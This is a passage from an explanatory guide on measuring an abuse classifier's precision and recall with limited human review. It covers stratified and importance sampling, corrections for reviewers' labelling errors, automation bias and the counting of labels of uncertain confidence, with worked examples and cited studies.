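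The optimal division also depends on abuse rates that the evaluator does not know yet. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes this division as generally infeasible because estimating the variance in each stratum would itself take many labels. A common compromise is a pilot, in which reviewers read a few cases from every stratum and the evaluator uses the results to divide the remaining reviews. But 500 pilot reviews in the low-scoring stratum would find no abuse 96% of the time, and the formula would then assign no more reviews to that stratum.

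One fix is to add an imaginary abusive case and an imaginary benign one to each stratum's pilot results. In the example, this makes low-scoring abuse look about 24 times as common as it is, so the evaluator assigns about 9,450 of the 10,000 reviews to that stratum. The standard error is then about 137, which is worse than 112 but much better than 200, so overestimating abuse in the low-scoring stratum does fairly little harm.

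### Tests on news comments and Reddit

EU law requires platforms to report the accuracy of automated moderation but doesn't define "accuracy". *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) tested stratified sampling with pilots to see whether it would be practical for platforms to report recall.

They began with the cost of simple random sampling. This is how many reviews it takes to estimate a prevalence to within a given percentage of its true value, with 95% confidence:

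| Prevalence | Within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

The number of reviews in each entry of the "within 20%" column should find about 85 to 96 abusive cases, which is close to Liu's rule of thumb of roughly 100 for a relative error of 20%. Halving the error takes four times as many reviews. At the 0.04% prevalence of the AI service's unflagged pool, the formula gives about 240,000 reviews for a 20% error, or about 190,000 after correcting for the pool's limited size. The operator would have to read almost a fifth of the pool to estimate that recall is between about 56% and 65%.

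Wei and colleagues ran their simulation on CivilComments, about 1.7 million comments from news sites that people had already labelled as toxic or not. Their filter removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. It removed 57,000 comments, 58% of which were toxic. The collection contained about 100,000 toxic comments, so the filter's recall was only 33%. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but a filter that removed nothing would have scored 94%.

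They then hid the labels and counted how many they had to reveal to estimate the toxicity rate among the remaining comments to within 20% of its true value, 4.1%. That would place recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. They trained a language model to score comments for toxicity and used the scores to form the strata. Compared with random sampling, the best designs reduced the number of reviews by up to half, and the worst didn't reduce it at all.

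Strata with equal numbers of comments worked better than strata covering equal ranges of scores. More strata helped only up to a point, because each needed its own pilot and the pilots began to use up the budget. When the researchers made toxicity rarer by applying a stricter definition, larger pilots helped but extra strata did not. Liu also favours few strata, citing textbook advice that more than about five to ten add little.

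For the Reddit study, Wei and colleagues looked for personal attacks in comments from six forums in December 2022. They divided each forum's visible comments into eight strata by score and labelled 50 from each, 400 in all. From these pilots they calculated how many reviews a full study would take:

| Forum | Attacks among visible comments | Reviews, random | Reviews, stratified | Saving | Recall, at most |
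|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 1,401 | 1,033 | 26% | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 2,142 | 1,425 | 33% | 13% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 3,556 | 2,477 | 30% | 41% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 2,567 | 1,488 | 42% | 18% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15% | 15% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7,591 | 5,027 | 33% | 84% |

The savings of 15% to 42% are smaller than the best ones in the simulation, but the scoring model was trained on a different forum, r/changemyview, and still helped on all six.

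The recall figures are upper bounds because Wei and colleagues could not read most of the removed comments and counted every removal as a correctly removed personal attack. This matters most for r/legaladvice, where moderators removed 7.65% of comments, many of them for being off topic. If only a tenth of all removals there were personal attacks, recall would be about 34% instead of 84%. Human moderators also made some of the removals, so the figures describe each forum's moderation as a whole rather than an automated classifier.

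The study's confidence intervals also look too narrow. The 1.5% estimate for r/legaladvice corresponds to 6 attacks among 400 comments, and the published 95% interval is 1.25% to 1.75%. Even with stratification, a count of 6 would normally give an interval of about 0.5% to 2.5%. The intervals for the other forums, where the pilots found between 12 and 28 attacks, look too narrow for the same reason. With a wider interval, the upper limit on recall in r/politics would still be low, but the savings estimated for each forum are rough.

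### Giving each case its own chance of review

Importance sampling takes the idea behind strata further and gives each case its own chance of selection, usually based on its score. The evaluator corrects for the uneven chances by weighting each case by the inverse of its chance. If an exchange had a 1 in 10 chance of review and turns out to be abusive, it counts as 10 missed exchanges. With πᵢ as the chance of selecting case i, and yᵢ = 1 if it is abusive and 0 if not, the estimate is

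M = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

summed over the reviewed cases. It is right on average even if the scores are poor, as long as every case has some chance of selection. Bad scores only make it less precise.

Liu shows that an item's chance of selection should rise with the square root of the abuse rate at its score. The optimal division of the AI service's reviews follows this rule almost exactly. Abuse is about 218 times as common in the high-scoring stratum as in the low-scoring one, and the evaluator samples the high-scoring stratum at about 15 times the rate, which is roughly the square root of 218. At YouTube, combining importance sampling with strata more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the interval by over 30%.

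A single rare find with a very large weight can distort the estimate. Suppose an AI service's classifier has caught 600 abusive exchanges and reviews suggest it missed 400, so estimated recall is 60%. A reviewer then finds abuse in an exchange that had a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection. That one exchange adds 5,000 to the missed count, and estimated recall falls to 10%. Discarding it as an outlier would be wrong, because the estimate is right on average only if such finds count in full. In most audits, reviewers find no such case and estimated recall is a little too high, but in the occasional audit where they do find one, it is far too low.

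*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) studies the security rules that developers write for AI coding agents. A language model sorted 4,661 pieces of text into three groups, and human reviewers checked 60 from each. The largest group, which the model had marked as unrelated to security, had 3,791 pieces, so each one reviewed represented about 63. The model's estimated recall was 67%, with an interval of 52% to 87%. The published figures imply that reviewers found six security rules in the largest group, and a seventh would have lowered the estimate to about 64%.

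Pinterest uses importance sampling to measure daily what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks items according to their views multiplied by a risk score. In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

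A simulation with 10,000 labels tested how strongly the score should influence selection. Multiplying views by the score narrowed the interval by 46% compared with using views alone. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items had very large weights. When the scores were made much less accurate, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals grew by 63%.

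Pinterest also checks whether a few heavily weighted items dominate a day's estimate, and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting an unexpected rise as real. This is sensible because one mistaken label on such an item could create a false trend. However, the experts check only the label, so an item keeps its weight if they confirm the violation.

An evaluator can also limit the weights in advance. Liu describes "defensive" sampling, which picks a fixed share of the cases uniformly at random and the rest by score. If the random share is 20%, no case can have more than five times the weight it would have in a simple random audit. For an audit of 10,000 cases at the AI service, that caps the weight at about 500. Liu suggests a random share of between 10% and 50%. The random share also offers some protection if offenders learn what the classifier looks for and their requests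 start to score lower.

### Learning where to look during the audit

If the scores are a poor guide to where the abuse is, the evaluator can correct the sampling plan as labels come in. Marchant and Rubinstein's method, adaptive importance sampling, works in rounds:

1. The evaluator uses the classifier's scores to make a first guess at how likely each case is to be abusive, and sets the selection chances accordingly.
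2. Reviewers label a small batch, and the evaluator records each case's weight.
3. The new labels update the guesses, including those for cases with similar scores.
4. The evaluator resets the selection chances and draws the next batch.

Each case keeps the weight from the round in which the evaluator drew it, so changing the sampling plan midway does not bias the weighted counts. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that the estimates approach the true value as the number of labels grows, provided that no case that could affect the result ever has a selection chance too close to zero.

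The method was tested on seven datasets, including one of card payments with about 580 genuine transactions for every fraud. After 2,000 labels, its estimates of the F1 score had the lowest or joint lowest error on six of them. On a dataset of product listings with about 1,000 negatives for every positive, simple random sampling and stratified sampling in proportion to size had at least ten times the squared error of the methods that favoured likely positives. Adapting the sampling made little difference where the original scores were already accurate.

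Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, compared adaptive and fixed designs for estimating a classifier's overall error rate. Their own method is fixed and uses importance sampling within strata. On a company dataset where the classifier was wrong in 0.44% of cases, estimates from 500 labels chosen this way had about a sixth of the squared error of estimates from 500 random labels. With 2,500 labels, importance sampling without strata did about as well as their method. On a small breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were misleading, and adding strata fixed the problem. Adaptive sampling was clearly better on images of handwritten digits, but only occasionally and slightly better on the cancer data. It requires reviewers to work in successive rounds, which may not suit an operator that sends out all its cases for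 labelling at once.

None of these methods helps much if the AI service's 80 low-scoring abusive exchanges look like the other 980,000 in every recorded respect. Reviewers would have to read about 12,250 exchanges from that stratum for each abusive one they found, and an adaptive method would have nothing to learn from until they found the first. They could read fewer only if the operator had some other signal, such as a user report or a link to a banned account, and could use it to form a smaller stratum where abuse is more common.

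## How do wrong labels change measured precision and recall?

The audit calculations so far assumed perfect reviewers, but real reviewers sometimes clear abusive exchanges or mark benign ones as abusive. Mistakes about benign exchanges distort measured recall far more, because there are so many more benign exchanges.

Two rates describe how reliable the labels are. Label sensitivity, a, is the chance that reviewers mark a truly abusive exchange as abusive. Label specificity, b, is the chance that they mark a truly benign exchange as benign, so 1 − b is the label false-positive rate.

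### Reviewers who err independently of the classifier

The simplest assumption is that reviewers are equally likely to recognise an abusive exchange whether or not the classifier flagged it, and equally likely to misjudge a benign one. Statisticians call this conditional independence. If a share q of some group of exchanges is truly abusive, reviewers will on average mark this share as abusive:

q* = a × q + (1 − b) × (1 − q)

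The first term is the abuse they recognise, and the second is the benign exchanges they mark by mistake.

Suppose the AI service's reviewers label all 1,000,000 exchanges, with a label sensitivity of 90% and a label specificity of 99%:

| | Abusive exchanges marked | Benign exchanges marked | Total marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 540 of 600 | 14 of 1,400 | 554 |
| Not flagged | 360 of 400 | 9,976 of 997,600 | 10,336 |
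| Total | 900 of 1,000 | 9,990 of 999,000 | 10,890 |

Measured precision is 554/2,000, or 27.7%, close to the true 30%. But measured recall is 554/10,890, or about 5%, far below the true 60%. Although the reviewers label 99% of exchanges correctly, more than nine in ten of the exchanges they mark as abusive are benign. Even a perfect classifier would have a measured recall of only 8% against these labels.

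In general, if p is the prevalence, R the true recall and f the classifier's false-positive rate,

measured recall = [a R p + (1 − b) f (1 − p)] / [a p + (1 − b)(1 − p)]

If reviewers never mark a benign exchange as abusive, b is 1 and the terms containing 1 − b are zero. Label sensitivity then cancels out, so measured recall equals true recall. If these reviewers missed half of all abuse, measured recall would still be correct at 60%, but measured precision would be 15%.

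The table shows how specific the labels must be when label sensitivity is 90%:

| Label specificity | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| 99.9% | 27.1% | 28.5% |
| 99.99% | 27.0% | 54.0% |
| 100% | 27.0% | 60.0% |

Label errors can also make precision look too high. If the labels have 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, measured precision exceeds true precision when true precision is below about 9%. A classifier whose flags were right 1% of the time would have a measured precision of nearly 2%.

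### The Rogan and Gladen correction

An operator that knows both label error rates can work backwards from the measured share to the true one. Multiplying out the equation for q* gives

q* = (a + b − 1) × q + (1 − b)

and solving for q gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

q = (q* + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

For the flagged exchanges, this is (27.7% − 1%) / 0.89, or 30%. In the unflagged pool, reviewers marked 10,336 exchanges. If the whole pool were benign, they would have marked 1% of 998,000, or 9,980, by mistake. Subtracting those leaves 356, and dividing by 0.89 gives the correct answer of 400 missed exchanges.

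The trouble is that 356 is a small difference between two large numbers, so a tiny error in the assumed label false-positive rate changes it enormously:

| Assumed label false-positive rate | Estimated missed exchanges | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95% | 960 | 38% |
| 1.00% | 400 | 60% |
| 1.05% | −161 | 137% |

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that an impossible estimate means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share. Here, reviewers marked 1.036% of the unflagged pool as abuse, so their false-positive rate there can't be much higher than that. An operator that rounded the negative estimate up to zero would miss this warning and report a recall of 100%.

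A wrong value for label sensitivity does not change the recall estimate, because the counts of caught and missed abuse are both divided by it. If the operator assumed 80% instead of 90%, it would estimate 676 caught and 451 missed exchanges, and estimated recall would still be 60%.

Measuring the label false-positive rate precisely enough is hard. If the operator tested its reviewers on 10,000 known benign exchanges, they would mark about 100 as misuse, give or take 10. That uncertainty alone gives the estimate of missed exchanges a standard error of about 1,100. Reducing the standard error to 100 would take more than 1.2 million known benign exchanges, which is more than the service's entire traffic.

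Reviewers' mistakes also add random error to an audit. In a random 1% of the unflagged pool, reviewers would mark about 103 exchanges as abusive, but fewer than 4 of those would actually be abusive. Even if the operator knew both label error rates exactly, the estimated number of abusive exchanges the classifier missed would have a standard error of about 1,140, compared with about 200 if reviewers made no mistakes.

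Edwards and colleagues describe 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier study had measured the test's sensitivity at 94% (208 of 221 infected people) and its specificity at 97% (31 of 32 uninfected people). Correcting for these error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the earlier study. If the test had given two false positives among them instead of one, the corrected prevalence would have been negative.

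Medical researchers have similar formulas for correcting a test's sensitivity and specificity. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* lists three of them, all of which require known error rates for the reference test as well as conditional independence. (Some methods estimate the error rates from several imperfect labels, without any trusted one.)

### Reviewing the apparent misses again

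A more practical remedy is to have a second reviewer check the 10,336 unflagged exchanges that the first reviewer marked as abusive, which make up about 1% of traffic. If the second reviewer makes errors as often as the first, and independently, they will confirm about 324 of the 360 real misses and about 100 of the 9,976 mistaken marks. Apparent misses then fall to about 424, and measured recall rises from 5% to 57%.

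The result is close to 60% partly by luck, because the 100 surviving mistakes roughly offset the 76 real misses that one reviewer or the other wrongly cleared. A third round would remove nearly all the remaining mistakes but also another tenth of the real misses, and measured recall would rise to 65%. Further rounds would push it towards 100%, because the operator would keep discarding missed abuse while leaving the count of caught abuse at 554. The operator can avoid this by also re-reviewing the flagged exchanges marked as abusive. Measured recall would then be 53% after two rounds and 60% after three.

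All of this depends on the second reviewer's mistakes being independent of the first's. Some benign exchanges, such as a realistic scene from a crime novel, may look abusive to every reviewer. If only one in ten of the exchanges wrongly marked abusive were like this, about 1,400 apparent misses would remain after the second review, and measured recall would be 28%.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed labels from four people who judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other. The same people reviewed the labels two months later. Labelling errors varied most between pairs (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale), less between people (0.30), and least between rounds (0.22). The odds of a wrong label were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for other pairs. Part of that difference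 arises because the researchers used patterns in the same labels to identify ambiguous pairs.

Asking the same reviewer again mainly corrects momentary slips, and asking a different one also helps with errors that come from the first reviewer's habits. For an ambiguous exchange, reviewers need more information, such as the rest of the conversation, or a clearer policy. Re-reviewing apparent misses cannot recover the 40 real misses that the first reviewer cleared, because nobody looks at those again.

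### When reviewers and the classifier make the same mistakes

Independent label errors made recall look much too low. If reviewers tend to agree with the classifier when it is wrong, recall and precision can both look too high.

Suppose the AI service's reviewers see the classifier's decision on each exchange. They accept all 600 correct flags but also 280 of the 1,400 wrong ones. They are less suspicious of unflagged exchanges and recognise only 200 of the 400 abusive ones the classifier missed. If they make no other mistakes, measured precision is 880/2,000, or 44%, while true precision is still 30%. Measured recall is 880/1,080, or 81%, while true recall is still 60%.

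Reviewers can make the same mistakes as the classifier even if they never see its output. A well-disguised request may fool both, and both may mistake a crime novel for a real plan. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which a test detects 80% of infections, while the reference test detects only 50% but never gives a false alarm. If the two tests miss infections independently, the measured sensitivity (recall) is the correct 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the measured sensitivity rises to 96%, because it is calculated only from infections the reference test detects, and the other test is more likely to detect those too.

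Shared errors can also distort a comparison between classifiers. In simulations reported in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference test usually had little effect on the estimated difference between two tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were closely correlated with those of the reference and the other's were not. An operator creates this situation if its reviewers can see the old classifier's scores while labeling the data used to compare it with a new one.

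Showing labellers a model's suggestions can greatly raise the model's measured score, even though the model hasn't changed. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people assigned themes to quotes from community discussions. Five people labelled each quote, and the majority decided. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who worked without help, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The Llama model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Taking a majority vote didn't prevent this, because all five people saw the same suggestions. The themes were subjective, so the unaided labels weren't necessarily right either.

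The design of the review form can also affect labels. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so they missed more errors but were no less accurate overall. People with favourable views of AI also missed more errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Everyone saw AI suggestions, so the experiment does not measure how people would have done without them. Still, an operator that makes reviewers write a justification only when they overturn a flag is probably raising its measured precision.

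What reviewers see also affects their accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in AI-written sentences with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. On 280 sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, people who saw its verdict together with its reasoning or confidence did worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong. People who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were right on 64.0% of the sentences it got wrong, compared with 61.5% for unaided people, a difference that could be chance. On the sentences it got right, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided people.

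These experiments mostly used people recruited online, and trained reviewers may be harder to sway. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and four without, all of which tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied the review of court rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some they would have avoided unaided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

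To measure how much seeing the classifier's score influences its reviewers, an operator can hide the score from a random half of them and compare the two groups' labels. This works only if flagged and unflagged exchanges arrive in the same queue, because reviewers who receive only flagged exchanges already know what the classifier decided. Reviewers who can't see the score can still miss the same abuse as the classifier. To find those cases, the operator needs evidence that the classifier did not have, such as a victim's report or a later police finding.

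### Carrying error rates over to new traffic

An operator can measure reviewers' error rates by slipping cases with known answers into their queue. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at a compressor factory, where a reviewer checks an automatic fault detector's alarms by listening to recordings. The reviewer heard 50 difficult recordings, half from machines with planted faults. He or she reached a decision on 40, catching 19 of 21 faults but clearing only 8 of 19 sound machines, a label specificity of 42%.

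That specificity of 42% did not apply to ordinary recordings. It would have led the reviewer to mark at least 58% of machines without alarms as faulty even if every machine were sound, but the reviewer marked only 13.3% of a sample of them. Feng and colleagues assumed a label false-positive rate of 5% to 10% for these machines, which puts their true fault rate between 4% and 10%. This range depends heavily on the assumed rate, which the planted-fault test did not measure because it covered only difficult recordings.

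Operators face a similar problem when traffic changes. If a writing competition brought the AI service more crime fiction, reviewers' false-positive rate might rise from 1% to 1.05%, and the old correction would no longer work. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, set out what has to stay the same when someone uses a classifier and an old set of labels to estimate prevalence in new data. Their account has two phases:

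1. In the calibration phase, people label a sample from a base dataset. The evaluator uses these labels to estimate what share of cases is truly positive at each score (the calibration curve), then combines the curve with the scores of the whole base dataset.
2. In the extrapolation phase, the evaluator has only scores for a new dataset, and must assume that some relationship between scores and true labels has not changed.

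One option is to assume a stable calibration curve, so that a case with a given score is as likely to be abusive as before. The other is to assume stable class-conditional densities, meaning that abusive and benign cases each have the same distribution of scores as before. The Rogan and Gladen correction makes a simple form of the second assumption by treating the error rates on abusive and benign cases as fixed.

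The two assumptions can give very different estimates. Suppose abuse at the AI service doubles to 2,000 exchanges, but recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. The classifier now raises about 2,600 flags. An evaluator who assumes that 30% of flags and 0.04% of other exchanges are still abusive will estimate about 1,180 abusive exchanges. One who assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged will correctly estimate 2,000.

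Wu and Resnick relate the choice to how the data arise. If people first decide to do something and then write accordingly, as a fraudster does, stable densities are the more natural assumption. If the label depends on how readers react to the words, as with toxic comments, a stable calibration curve may be more plausible, though it needs further assumptions. They simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier:

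| What really stayed stable | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate assuming stable densities | Estimate assuming stable curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Densities | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Both classifiers gave good estimates when the assumption was right, but the wrong assumption put the strong classifier's estimates off by a few points and made the weak classifier's useless.

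They also estimated how many comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube were toxic in each week of 2022, using about 1,150 labelled comments per platform from August 2021. The choice of assumption affected the estimates much more than sampling error did. Late in the year, Twitter/X was estimated to be less toxic than Reddit under stable densities but more toxic under a stable curve. In May the toxicity classifier changed and began giving lower scores. The stable-density estimates fell sharply, while the stable-curve estimates, using a curve refitted for the new version, barely moved. This favours the stable curve for these data, since toxicity probably did not drop on all three platforms that week.

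Wu and Resnick suggest labelling a second sample from the new data to see which relationship held. Another check is to repeat the estimate with an independent classifier, because the better assumption should give similar estimates with both classifiers. But if the reviewers' idea of abuse has changed, neither relationship can safely be applied to the new data.

### Error rates that differ by category

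A single error rate can hide large differences between kinds of abuse. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compares an expert ranking of AI security risks with 6,639 reported incidents, which three language models sorted into 20 categories. Precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions, but 13% for weaknesses in the databases that models search for relevant text.

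A simple correction multiplies the number of incidents the models put in a category by the precision for that category, then divides by the recall. If the models put 100 incidents in a category with 13% precision and 50% recall, 13 of them belong there and the true number is about 26. Low precision by itself lowers the corrected count, and only missed incidents can raise it, although the study describes low-precision categories as getting large upward corrections.

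Precision and recall are estimates, sometimes based on very little data. In one study, a category had only a single precision check, which left a 90% interval of 3% to 78% for its precision. The study therefore used a Bayesian model that treats each category's precision and recall as uncertain, drew 16,000 sets of plausible incident rates, and ranked the categories in each set. Leaks of sensitive information ranked roughly between 1st and 6th in 90% of the draws, but prompt injection could rank anywhere from 4th to 18th, and two newer risks from 6th to 20th.

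Some of these intervals still depend on guesses. All 323 hand checks of precision used records from software-security databases, so for the 342 records of wider AI harms the model gave equal probability to every precision from 0% to 100%. For 16 of the 20 categories, nobody had measured recall on the harm records either, and the model used an assumed value of around 1%, which multiplies a count by roughly 100. Misinformation ranked 2nd, with an interval of 1st to 5th, but that rank depends largely on the harm records.

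The models may also have influenced the human labels used to measure their precision and recall. A single reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents from the text alone, then saw the models' votes and chose a final label. The first label differed from the models' consensus about 75% of the time, but the final label differed in only 553 cases (46%), so the reviewer switched to the models' answer in roughly 350 or more cases. These switches may have corrected the reviewer's mistakes, but if the reviewer was deferring to the models, the precision figures are too high. The study published the first and final labels separately, so other researchers can score the models against the first ones.

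## How should labels of different confidence be counted?

So far, we have assumed that reviewers mark every exchange as either abusive or benign. In practice, reviewers are often unsure, and many operators let them choose a label tier that reflects their confidence. Measured precision and recall then depend on which tiers count as abuse, even if no reviewer makes a mistake.

### Why few cases get a firm label

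At the invented AI service, reviewers might grade a flag as confirmed if a victim's report or a police finding supports it, probable if the request is explicit but nothing shows what the user did next, and unclear if an innocent reading is just as plausible. Most cases keep their first grade, because changing it takes evidence that may not exist or an investigation that nobody has time for. A "benign" grade often means only that the reviewer found nothing wrong.

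Some organisations also use grades that don't simply mark a flag as right or wrong. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) describes security incidents that analysts at Microsoft's customers graded as 19% true positives, 35% false positives and 46% benign positives. A benign positive is an alert that correctly reports something harmless, such as an authorised security test. Precision is 19% if only true positives count as correct, and 65% if benign positives do too. The analysts did not grade every type of incident, so neither figure covers all alerts.

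Malware researchers often grade files by how many antivirus products detect them. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) used VirusTotal, which scans each file with about 70 products. They called a file benign if no product detected it at least 30 days after it first appeared, and malicious if five or more unrelated products did. They discarded the files in between.

### Five precisions from the same flags

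Suppose the AI service's reviewers grade its 2,000 flags as follows (the figures are illustrative):

| Tier | Flags | Truly abusive | True abuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Probable | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Unclear | 500 | 130 | 26% |
| Benign | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |

The operator sees only the number of flags in each tier. It can turn them into a precision in at least five ways:

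| Counting rule | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Count confirmed flags only | 200 / 2,000 | 10% |
| Count confirmed and probable flags | 500 / 2,000 | 25% |
| Count confirmed, probable and unclear flags | 1,000 / 2,000 | 50% |
| Count confirmed and probable flags, drop unclear ones | 500 / 1,500 | 33% |
| Weight each tier by its true abuse rate | 600 / 2,000 | 30% |

If the confirmed and benign labels are all correct, true precision lies between 10% and 50%. To narrow that range, the operator has to find out how much abuse the middle tiers contain.

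It can do this with an audit sample from each tier. Reviewers investigate the sampled cases more thoroughly than usual, for example by reading the whole conversation and the account's history, and the share they find abusive becomes the tier's weight. If tier t has n_t flags and weight w_t, then

precision = Σ n_t w_t / Σ n_t

Suppose the reviewers audit 100 flags from each tier except the confirmed one. On average they find 90 abusive flags in the probable sample, 26 in the unclear sample and none in the benign sample, which gives the correct precision of 30%. The standard error is about one percentage point, and nearly 90% of the variance comes from the unclear tier, so extra reviews should mostly go there. Even if the reviewers find no abuse in 100 benign flags, that tier could still hold about 30 abusive flags by the rule of three, which would raise precision to 31.5%.

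Some cases will stay unclear even after an audit. Suppose 500 of 2,000 flags are in the unclear tier and a fifth of those can't be resolved. The operator should then report precision as a range five points wide, since those 100 flags could all be correct or all be wrong. The weights also need updating when reviewers' habits change or a new classifier flags different kinds of exchange, because the "unclear" label may then cover different cases.

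### Counting caught and missed abuse by the same rule

For recall, the same tiers must count as abuse in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose scaling up an audit of the AI service's unflagged pool gives 40 confirmed exchanges, 100 probable ones and 9,000 unclear ones, of which 40, 90 and 270 are actually abusive.

| Tiers counted as abuse | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 200 | 40 | 83% |
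| Confirmed and probable | 500 | 140 | 78% |
| Confirmed, probable and unclear | 1,000 | 9,140 | 10% |
| All tiers, weighted by true abuse rate | 600 | 400 | 60% |

An operator can get very different recall figures by mixing confidence standards within one calculation. If it counts every suspicious flag as a catch but counts only confirmed misses, recall is 1,000/1,040, or 96%. If it counts only confirmed catches but includes probable cases in the total, recall is 200/640, or 31%.

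Even a consistent counting rule gives the wrong recall here unless the confidence tiers are weighted. A third of the caught abuse is confirmed, but only a tenth of the missed abuse is, because investigators spend their time on flagged cases. The 83% is therefore the recall for confirmed abuse, and an operator that publishes it should describe it that way.

The weights have to come from separate audits of flagged and unflagged cases. Among unclear exchanges, 26% of those the classifier flagged are abusive, compared with only 3% of those it let through. If the operator used 26% for both groups, it would estimate 2,470 missed cases and a recall of about 20%.

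### Why dropping unclear cases flatters a classifier

Many evaluators leave out unclear cases so that every remaining case has a firm label. This usually makes a classifier look better, because cases that are hard for reviewers tend to be hard for the classifier too. Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. A diagnostic test looks most accurate in a study that compares obviously ill patients with obviously healthy ones, and does worse among the patients doctors see in practice.

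Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) measured the size of the effect in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*. They ran several antibody tests on blood from 856 people in a German population study and compared the results with a reference test, which measured how strongly the blood blocked the virus in the laboratory. When they removed the 241 people with middling reference results and recalculated from the remaining samples, one antibody test's sensitivity rose from 85.3% to 95.9%, and another's from 93.9% to 100%. Specificity hardly changed, since it was already above 99% for both.

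Malware researchers who discard apps that only a few antivirus products detect can lose more than half of all detected apps. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found that requiring four detections excludes over 56% of the apps that at least one product detects in AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps. They rebuilt two datasets with different thresholds and retested a malware classifier. On one dataset, its average F1 score over the test period was 0.84 with a threshold of 15 detections, 0.83 with 4 and 0.77 with 2. On the other, harder dataset, changing the threshold made no significant difference. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) tested detectors on such discarded apps alone and concluded that leaving them out artificially boosts performance.

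Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had detected at first. Their classifier scored a malicious file above a benign one 99.7% of the time on the ordinary test set, but 95.4% of the time when the malicious file was one of these evasive ones, so it ranked pairs wrongly about fifteen times as often. This supports the idea that the same files are hard for antivirus products and classifiers alike, although these files eventually got firm labels and so aren't the ones that were discarded.

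Dropping a tier affects precision less predictably than recall. It raises true precision only if the tier's abuse rate is below that of the other flags. At the AI service, 26% of unclear flags are abusive, compared with 31% of the others. The 33% precision figure is two points higher than that 31% because it counts every probable flag as abusive. If most unclear flags were abusive, dropping them would make precision look too low.

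It also matters why cases are unclear. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety tests for small language models, found that ambiguous labels were concentrated among low-quality or hard-to-interpret answers. Counting each ambiguous answer as half unsafe would therefore partly measure how badly the model writes.

### When reviewers disagree about the policy

A reviewer may be unsure of a label because facts are missing or because the policy is unclear. If nobody knows who made a card payment, the payment still has a true label, and a call to the cardholder might reveal it. Reviewers may know exactly what a user wrote in a violent joke and still disagree about whether the policy forbids it. More investigation won't settle that disagreement, and the joke may have no single true label until somebody decides what the policy means.

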